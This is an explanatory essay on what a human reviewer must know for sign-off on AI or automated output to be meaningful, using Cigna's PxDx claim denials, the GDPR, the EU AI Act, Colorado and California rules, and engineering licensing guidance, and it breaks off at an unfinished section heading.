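# What a human reviewer must know for sign-off on AI output to mean anything

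## What a signature on AI output claims

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. The output may be a reading of a scan, a legal brief, a piece of software or a decision to refuse someone money. Laws and professional rules increasingly require this review. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, for example, and insurance laws in many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The review usually ends in a *sign-off*, a named person's recorded approval, without which nobody may use the output. The *reviewer* is the person whose sign-off the rule requires.

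A reviewer's signature can follow an hour of checking or a single click, and the patient, client or court that later relies on it usually cannot tell which. The American health insurer Cigna is an unusually well-documented example. Journalists obtained internal records of how quickly its doctors signed, and a federal court has since considered what a doctor's signature was supposed to mean.

### Cigna's PxDx system

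Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In the ordinary process, staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director reviews it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica with The Capitol Forum (2023), cites former executives who put the cost of a denial at up to a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost Cigna less than denying the claim.

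More than a decade ago, Cigna found a way to avoid that expense. A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses Cigna would accept as a reason for each. The company named the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the codes on an incoming claim with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director to sign.

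Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about forty hours at that average pace.

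Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the letters. His doctor had suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test in the fall of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because, according to the letter a medical director had signed, the test was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was needed to reveal one. He then went to an independent reviewer, who examined his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

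Cigna disputes much of this account. In *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments*, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of low-cost procedures. In an undated fact sheet, Cigna puts the number at about 50 and says that the software automatically approves 94 percent of the claims it handles, that the review happens after treatment, and that medical directors do review the mismatches. It also says that PxDx matches codes and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx may well be too simple to call AI, but this matters little to what the signature means, since the doctors would be in the same position if a language model had proposed the denials.

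Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a court decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a legal claim, so the judge accepted for the ruling the allegation that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request. The plaintiffs said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its doctors did decide, because they operated the system. Even under the standard most favorable to Cigna, the court rejected a reading of the plans that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law separately requires a competent licensed clinician to make such denials. The court found a plausible violation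 of that law too, remarking that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

Other parts of the ruling favored Cigna. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because no plaintiff had pointed to a plan term that entitled them to the tests. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims, and they offered nothing to contradict it.

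No trial has tested the facts. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and both sides were still taking depositions. The parties proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class-action status, and the court's schedule put the trial at the end of November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, and it is legally still an allegation, though it rests on the company's own documents.

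### Three claims in one signature

A signature like the one on van Terheyden's letter can mean that the output is right, that the signer made a stated check, or that the signer will answer for the result. People tend to assume it means all three, but the Cigna case shows that one can be true without the others.

Two Cigna doctors ruled against van Terheyden. According to ProPublica, the medical director who signed the original denial had not looked at his file. The doctor who handled the appeal evidently had, because the second letter refers to what the records did and did not contain. If the independent reviewer was right, that doctor checked the file and still reached the wrong answer. Conversely, some of the denials that nobody examined were presumably correct, since the list was meant, as Muney told ProPublica, to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful.

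The lawsuit's claims have divided in the same way. The claim for unpaid benefits, which required the plaintiffs to show that their plans covered the tests and the denials were therefore wrong, failed. The surviving claim, that a doctor should have decided and did not, can succeed even if every denial was correct.

In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that its medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared largely the same material. A doctor who read it carefully might notice a faulty match, but would have little chance of noticing that someone had entered the wrong code or that the patient's history justified the test anyway. So even by Cigna's own account, a doctor who signs is vouching for a fairly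 narrow check.

Answering for the result, by contrast, requires no knowledge, since anyone can accept responsibility for a document without reading it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for what can follow, when the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organization behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger, warning of oversight arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

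Cigna's medical directors fit this description in part. The letters carried their names, and ProPublica later published three directors' names, each with the number of PxDx denials that director had handled in two months. Yet they did not decide most of what determined a denial. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. A company presentation estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. The decision that mattered to those patients was this change to the list, which no medical director made by clicking. Still, the lawsuit names the company as defendant and not its doctors, so the doctors have not taken the legal blame.

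Answerability is still useful because it gives the patient someone to challenge and gives a signer who can check the output a good reason to do so. When the signer cannot check it, answerability determines who is blamed for errors but does not change how many there are.

### Approving and overseeing

Requiring a person's approval may not be a strong safeguard, even though nothing can happen without it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains why by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process would stop, the person is a "gate". If the output would go out anyway, but the person could have blocked or changed it, the person is a "switch". A compulsory sign-off always makes the signer a gate, even if signing has become routine.

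Neither position guarantees that anyone is paying attention. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term *human overseer* for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene when necessary, who is in a position to do so, and whose involvement is meant to reduce the risks from AI substantially. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, does not become an overseer by clicking. (Laws are looser with the word and may apply it to anyone whom they put in charge of a review.)

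A reviewer who approves a sound output has no more effect on it than one who approves everything. The first reviewer's approval still provides assurance because they would have stopped a defective output. Requiring every output to be reviewed doesn't provide that assurance if the reviewer never rejects anything.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight, by definition, comes from outside the chain of decision. That is debatable, because a radiologist who must sign every report a program drafts, and who reads each scan before signing, seems to oversee the program in the ordinary sense. They accept that one person can hold both roles but consider the combination risky, because someone who has to keep a process moving is badly placed to assess it with detachment. They suggest that another person, further from the daily work, should look at overall patterns, or that the system should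 show reviewers where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but its practical point holds under either definition. Compulsory approval gives the reviewer the power to stop an output, but the organization still has to supply the preparation, information and time.

Another Cigna doctor's work shows what an approver's sign-off can mean when those things are present. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who worked for the company for nearly 15 years and reviewed files that its nurses had prepared. Day kept finding mistakes in them, such as the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one case a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, and the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. By her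 account, her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes and told her to work faster, and in 2020 they warned that she might lose her job. Nurses, not software, had prepared these files, but Day's signature, unlike a batch signature, was evidence that a doctor had checked the patient's file.

### When a sign-off carries information

Day's reviews were *substantive*, meaning that their result depended on whether the work was right. *Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs that the reviewer would have approved even if they were wrong. A quick review can be substantive, because some errors are visible at a glance. A conscientious reviewer who spends an hour on a document but lacks the knowledge to recognize its errors is still rubber-stamping.

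Two rates describe how a reviewer performs. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Both are needed because anyone can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. Organizations often track a simpler number, the *override rate*, which is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the reviewer rejects or changes. This number can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects one output in ten at random has an override rate of 10 percent and looks busy, but is just as likely to reject a right output as a wrong one.

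A sign-off is evidence that an AI output is right only if the reviewer approves wrong outputs less often than right ones. If the reviewer approves both equally often, knowing that an output was signed gives no information about its quality.

One common reason for failing the test is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. Suppose a program marks possible bleeding on brain scans. If the program marks a bleed that isn't there and the radiologist reports it because of the mark, researchers call this an error of commission. If the program misses a real bleed and the radiologist assumes the scan is clear because nothing was marked, that is an error of omission. A review that covers only what the machine has flagged cannot catch omissions. PxDx had this problem because the doctors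 saw the mismatches, while the claims the software approved went straight to payment.

Automation bias may not be the best explanation of the PxDx signatures, though. The term describes a reviewer who could have checked but relied on the machine instead. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors had no patient record in front of them to check.

To apply the test to PxDx, one would treat each proposed denial as an output and compare how often doctors refused to sign unjustified denials with how often they refused to sign justified ones. Neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's fact sheet gives the number of proposed denials that doctors sent back. Appeals would not supply the missing data, because Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most of the wrong ones would have gone unnoticed.

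## Finding out what the law asks of the reviewer

The Cigna ruling depended on the meaning of "a doctor's decision" in particular insurance plans and one California statute. Other laws define human involvement in decisions more generally. Some exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions if a person was really involved, which gives organizations a reason to claim that a person decided. Others require that involvement, either from the start or when the person affected asks for it.

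The laws below regulate the reviewer's authority, competence, information and time, and the records that could prove the reviewer had them. None of these laws requires an organization to know the share of errors its reviewers catch.

### The GDPR and Uber's drivers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

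An organization can't avoid these rules by having an employee simply confirm whatever the software decided, under guidelines that the European data protection authorities revised in 2018. The employee needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, the organization should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when it assesses the system's privacy risks.

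The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that a specialist risk team had investigated the cases, and that two team members had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the employees' involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before deciding.

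On paper, Uber's process looked better than many, with specialist staff and a second opinion. But because Uber claimed that people had made the decisions, it had to show that those people were able to make them, and it had little evidence of this. The court did not need to find that the employees were incompetent. An organization in the same position would want to collect evidence, before anyone sues, of each reviewer's training and what they examined in each case.

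SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for banks and argued that any decision about a loan was the bank's. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score when a loan officer makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

### The British tests

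The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version, in force since February 2026, let organizations make significant decisions by software alone in most cases. The organization must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

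Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Its only guidance on what makes involvement meaningful is that one must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work. Article 22D allows the government to specify further, by regulation, what counts as meaningful involvement.

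The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces these rules, found that recruiters rubber-stamped low scores. This is unsurprising, because a recruiter has to read a high-scoring application eventually, since the next step is an interview, while reading a low-scoring one takes just as long and usually leads nowhere. If the recruiter confirms low scores without reading the applications, those rejections are solely automated in law, regardless of whose name is on the letter. An employer could therefore pass the test for the applicants it interviews but fail it for those it rejects, even though it uses the same software and staff for both.

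British public bodies also have an older duty, from a 1976 dispute over schools. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan to abolish selective schools, and the House of Lords ruled the order unlawful. Lord Diplock said the issue was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This *Tameside* duty falls on whoever holds the power to decide. An official who adopts a program's recommendation must therefore have made reasonable inquiries, and reading the recommendation may not be enough.

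The duty is so flexible that it is weak. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and the duty doesn't require any particular training, minimum time or form of record. But it does cover whether the official found out enough about the case, which the data protection tests can miss.

South Wales Police used facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. In a related 2020 ruling, *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The force pointed to the officer's check, but the judges found this insufficient, partly because people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. So having a competent reviewer at the end of a process doesn't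 excuse the organization from investigating the tool.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organization that uses it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing claims for public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

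Article 14 mostly lists things an overseer should know about the system. An overseer could know all of them and still know little about lending or the loan applicant. The "competence" required by Article 26 presumably has to include knowledge of both, but the Act does not define the term. Neither article mentions time, although "support" in Article 26 arguably includes it.

The Act is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Separate verification is useful because a second reviewer who merely agrees with the first adds little.

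Article 26 requires organizations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs can show what the system produced and perhaps when someone approved it, but usually not what that person considered.

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has deferred them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

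### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, goes into more detail than any of these. It replaced a broader AI law that had never taken effect. The bill covers *automated decision-making technology*, or ADMT, which processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and other outputs used in decisions about individuals. It applies when such an output "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

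Someone who gets a bad outcome from such a decision can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

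"Primary evidence" presumably means records such as the job application or the payment history, rather than the score that software derived from them. If the former employees' account is accurate, Cigna's doctors would have failed this part.

The ban on defaulting to the output is the hardest requirement to prove a reviewer has met or broken, because it is the only one that concerns how the reviewer reasons. A reviewer who confirms a hundred outputs in a row may have deferred to the software each time, or may have checked every output and found it correct.

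Much of the information about the system has to come from its developer. Colorado law therefore requires developers to give their customers a description of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. Developers don't have to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets. These requirements should be workable for a scoring formula with a dozen inputs, but even the developer of a large language model may struggle to say which factors produced a particular recommendation.

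### A score that the hiring manager saw

The review on request comes after the decision, but what the first decision-maker did helps to determine whether the law applies at all. If a manager decided independently and the score made no difference, the tool did not materially influence the decision, and the applicant has no right to the review.

Employers might be expected to say this often. The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on November 19, 2026 make it harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that an output materially influenced the decision if it gives "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the organization reviewed it before or during the decision. The organization then has to rebut the presumption with evidence about the person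 who decided. Relevant evidence includes that this person:

- independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the organization made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies even if the manager gave the score no weight, because the score "was seen by the decision maker during the decision". According to the rules, the employer can probably rebut the presumption, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review".

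The work samples and interviews are substantial information other than the score. Dated interview notes would help show that the manager had time to consider this information and did so. The employer would also want to show that the manager was free to choose a low-scoring candidate and knew the job well enough to judge the samples. If the employer can show all this, the tool falls outside the law for this decision.

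If the manager hires the first person on a ranked list without an independent review, the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with, even if that person was the best candidate. The employer must then notify each rejected candidate within 30 days and explain the part the tool played, and any of them can ask for a human review. The presumption does not settle whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

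In the earlier draft of August 2026, the presumption applied only if the output was also consistent with the final outcome, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a guide by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. The draft also offered two standards for rebutting the presumption, which differed mainly in how difficult rebuttal would be, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough for the presumption to apply, and the employer can now use a departure from the score as part of a defense.

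The evidence on the list shows that a manager could have judged independently, but not that they did. A manager who knows before the interview that a candidate scored 92 out of 100 may warm to the candidate because of the score, and the interview notes would not show it. Departures from the output are better evidence of independence but, like the override rate, they don't measure accuracy. A manager who agrees every time because the software is good will have no departures to show.

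The example also assumes that the manager meets every candidate. Elsewhere, the August draft describes an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Careful interviews with those 10 would not show that anyone had reviewed the other 77.

### The review that a rejected applicant can request

Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the person who conducts the review on request should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. They must understand the subject well enough for the nature of the decision and the harm it can do. Their training must cover objectivity, the information the system used, and the subject, well enough for them to tell whether further evidence would be worth examining.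 Upper management must not steer them, and the organization must protect them from retaliation.

The draft distinguishes checking the software from checking the evidence. In one example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations of the rental agreement, but the tenant has proof that investigations cleared them of some of these. The software never had that information, so rerunning it would be pointless, and the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence. In a variation, the data are correct and show that the tenant always paid on time and never broke the rules. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and should examine the software. If the landlord can't fix it, the reviewer must consider the evidence afresh.

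In a third, less convincing example, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and the draft says no review of the underlying evidence is necessary. That seems hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. The reviewer's check would catch a misapplied threshold, but not a wrong credit score. Confirming a PxDx mismatch has the same weakness.

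The draft also bars automated help with the review: "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review." The adopted rules reportedly keep this ban, and Staney quotes them as saying that AI "may not assist". The ban prevents an organization from answering a complaint about one program with the output of another, which might share the first program's faults or give the reviewer something new to defer to.

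The bar's scope depends on the definition of ADMT. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that an individual uses solely to summarize, organize, translate or present information for human review of administrative processing. If the bar covers only ADMT, a reviewer could arguably still ask a language model to summarize a long file, but not to recommend an outcome. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because leaving the tenant's best evidence out of a summary largely decides the case. A broader ban would avoid this problem, but a reviewer with a 2,000-page file and no software to search it may miss more than a reviewer who has such help.

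According to Staney, the adopted rules also give the organization 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review. Unlike the "time reasonably necessary" in the hiring example, these limits protect the applicant from delay and do not guarantee the reviewer any particular amount of time with the file.

The August draft is most demanding about records. The organization must keep the reviewer's identity, authority and training, timestamps, the primary evidence available, the reviewer's access to information about the system, the result and a written justification. It must also give the applicant reasons that refer to the evidence and do not just repeat the system's general logic. The statute separately requires organizations to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. From these records, an outsider could see that a reviewer spent forty seconds on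 a case or gave the same reason in every one, though not necessarily whether the result was right.

The statute grants this right only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large exception. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed seven factors for deciding whether a review is reasonable, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The organization has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also set out when a company may decline a request.

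When the availability of qualified reviewers counts as a factor, a shortage of them becomes a reason to excuse an organization from reviewing a system's decisions, even though it may keep using the system. One could as easily conclude that an organization with no one competent to review such decisions should not automate them.

### When Colorado can enforce its rules

The statute and the rules take effect on January 1, 2027, but the state cannot enforce them yet. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and, according to Tech Jack Solutions, Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed on April 27 to suspend enforcement. The suit continued after the legislature replaced that law. Staney reports that, as of December 3, the court's order kept enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's decision, and the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

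Even after that, only the attorney general can enforce the act. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says that until 2030 the attorney general must give an organization 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before acting. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, so a rejected applicant who receives a careless review can complain to the state but cannot use this law to take the employer to court.

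The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still asked for more time. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) proposed that the duties begin at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber pointed out that such a promise doesn't bind anyone later. It would also make ordinary rubber-stamping a low enforcement priority, because rubber-stamping is more often careless than intentional.

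### California's separate rules

California's new privacy regulations take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but treat human involvement the way the GDPR does. They cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists the three conditions under which a person's involvement keeps a system outside the rules. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

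A California employer therefore has a strong incentive to make its reviewers competent, or at least to say they are, because competent review removes the duties altogether. In Colorado, a tool that merely assists a decision can be covered, and a competent reviewer helps only if the employer can show that the score did not matter. The hiring manager who interviews everyone and gives some weight to the score would probably take the tool outside California's rules but not Colorado's.

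Where the California rules apply, a business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law has no minimum size and also applies to nonprofits.

California also has a law specifically about work, SB 947, signed in September 2026. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software alone and calls for a person to look at evidence beyond the software's output. The Amsterdam court found that Uber lacked a similar kind of review.

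The governor vetoed another California bill, AB 2575, which concerned clinicians who override decision-support software. The bill addressed a real problem, because authority to override means little to someone who expects to suffer for using it, as Debby Day's account of her work at Cigna shows. Of the tests described here, only Colorado's draft expressly protects the reviewer from retaliation.

### Comparing the demands

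| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Records and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines and the Uber judgment | Can change the decision | Enough to change it; Uber had to show its staff's qualifications | All relevant data | Not specified | Organization records the degree of involvement and must substantiate it |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined, but the extent of profiling matters | Not specified | Involvement must be "meaningful"; regulations may say more |
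| UK *Tameside* duty | Official already has the power to decide | Not specified | Whatever reasonable inquiries would obtain | Not specified | No set record; a court asks whether the inquiries were reasonable |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard, override or stop the system | "Necessary" competence and training | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Not specified | System logs for at least six months |
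| Colorado, original decision | Can conduct an independent review | Expertise in the subject | Substantial information besides the output | What is reasonably necessary | Organization must rebut a presumption; departures from the output help |
| Colorado, review on request | Can approve, modify or override | Training; in the August draft, subject knowledge that matches the stakes | Primary evidence, and the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | Organization must finish within 45 days | Three years of records; in the August draft, timestamps and written reasons |
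| California privacy regulations | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |

Only the columns on competence and information are about what reviewers know. Authority, time and protection from retaliation determine whether reviewers can act on what they know, and records let someone else examine the review later.

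These laws require different kinds of knowledge. Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about understanding the system, while the *Tameside* duty is about finding out the facts of the case. Colorado's law requires both, as well as knowledge of the subject. One kind of knowledge cannot replace another. Cigna's medical directors would have met a requirement for authority or medical knowledge but, by the former employees' account, not one for knowing the facts of the case.

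## Meeting the standards of licensing bodies

The EU's AI Act requires a reviewer to have the "necessary" competence but doesn't define the word. Licensing bodies have to be more exact, because they decide who may sign professional work and discipline people who sign it improperly. Engineering boards have the most exact requirements, which build on a rule about seals that long predates today's AI.

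### Responsible charge

An American engineer who issues final plans for a bridge or a water system stamps them with a personal seal. State rules allow this only if the engineer had *responsible charge* of the work, meaning direct control and detailed knowledge of it. North Carolina's administrative code, for example, forbids engineers to sign or seal any document unless they were in responsible charge. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) applies that rule to work done with AI.

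The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a professional association that cannot license engineers, defines the term more fully. According to NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions or supervise whoever makes them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer had no part in the design.

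An engineer who receives a stranger's plans, checks every dimension and finds no mistakes still can't seal them, because finished plans leave out much of what the team considered. An engineer who directed the work knows which soil data the team discarded and why it rejected a deeper foundation, while someone who sees only the drawings has to guess. The rule also makes it harder for engineers to sell their seals to people who have no license.

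The meaning of "directing the work" is less clear when a program does the drafting. The program can turn a page of instructions into a set of drawings within minutes, and the engineer may see none of the steps in between. NSPE's ethics board compares the program to an intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge what comes back, and accept it only after understanding it.

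### NCEES and North Carolina

American licensing boards coordinate through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. Under the statement, professionals keep ultimate responsibility for their decisions and must not use AI to practice outside their competence. They should understand what AI can and can't do in their field. They must independently check an output before using it. The documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions should be clear enough for others to verify the result.

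NCEES leaves the details to its member boards, and its statement does not bind engineers by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 under the title *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

North Carolina's board had approved its more specific guidelines on July 16, 2025. Engineers must already be competent, through education and experience, in the kind of project they use AI for. They may give the AI only data they have verified as accurate and complete. They should know the project's scope, needs and limitations well enough to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and should understand what the tool can and cannot do. They must also keep records of inputs, outputs, processing methods and validation.

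The most demanding provision is that the engineer must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This doesn't require the engineer to actually reproduce every output. The wording also doesn't rule out ordinary software, so an engineer could check a beam sized by AI by redoing the calculation in a conventional structural program. For an AI-written report, the board presumably means that the engineer must be able to reproduce the findings, since nobody could reproduce the text word for word.

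The guidelines are harder to apply to optimization. Suppose an AI program searches a million layouts for a roof truss and finds one that uses a fifth less steel. An engineer could confirm by conventional calculation that the truss is strong enough, but might never have found that layout alone. Read literally, the guidelines might prevent the engineer from sealing the design even after checking it properly. Every kind of reviewer faces the question of whether a signer must be able to do the work unaided or only to check it.

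### British Columbia, Alberta and Newfoundland

Canadian regulators put more weight on knowing the tool. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, tells engineers not to use AI if they aren't competent to identify its risks. Similarly, *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, says engineers should not use a tool if they can't competently judge its limitations and the validity of its results.

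APEGA otherwise wants engineers to treat AI results like those from software, a calculator or a lookup table, by confirming that they are accurate and appropriate. The comparison is slightly too reassuring, because a lookup table gives the same value every time, while British Columbia's advisory warns that some AI systems give different answers to identical questions, or answers that are plausible but false.

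Engineers and Geoscientists BC adapts its existing procedure for checking design software to AI. An engineer can test design software on a calculation with a known answer, such as a textbook exercise, or compare its output with a calculation by hand. For AI, the engineer may also have to note the make and version, run a range of test cases and record the results. If the system keeps learning while in use, the engineer may need to validate its outputs every time. Engineers must keep project records for at least 10 years. A second professional must independently review any work that the risk assessment rates as high-risk.

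The advisory is stricter about projects with safety or environmental risks, where it says engineers should not rely on an AI output unless they understand the underlying processes and the reasoning behind it. This requirement is reasonable for a formula but may be impossible to meet for a large language model, since even the model's developer often can't explain a particular answer.

Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), the provincial regulator, dealt with this problem eighteen months later. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers, see how it responds to changed inputs, and look for conditions in which it fails. But PEGNL accepts that full verification may not be practical for tools whose internal logic nobody can inspect. Engineers who use such tools must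 show that the vendor is reputable and has documented the tool's limitations, and that the tool suits the job. They must also review its outputs more closely to make up for what they can't learn about the tool.

This exchange of one kind of knowledge for another seems sensible, but it works only when the engineer has another way to check the output. PEGNL requires independent verification "using traditional methods or professional judgment", which could allow judgment alone. Recalculating the stability of a slope is much better evidence than finding the AI's figure plausible. The guideline's examples are stricter than its wording. An engineer may let AI optimize a structural design and then manually verify it against the building codes, but may not rely solely on AI for an earthquake analysis.

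### The engineer who checked the report but not the plans

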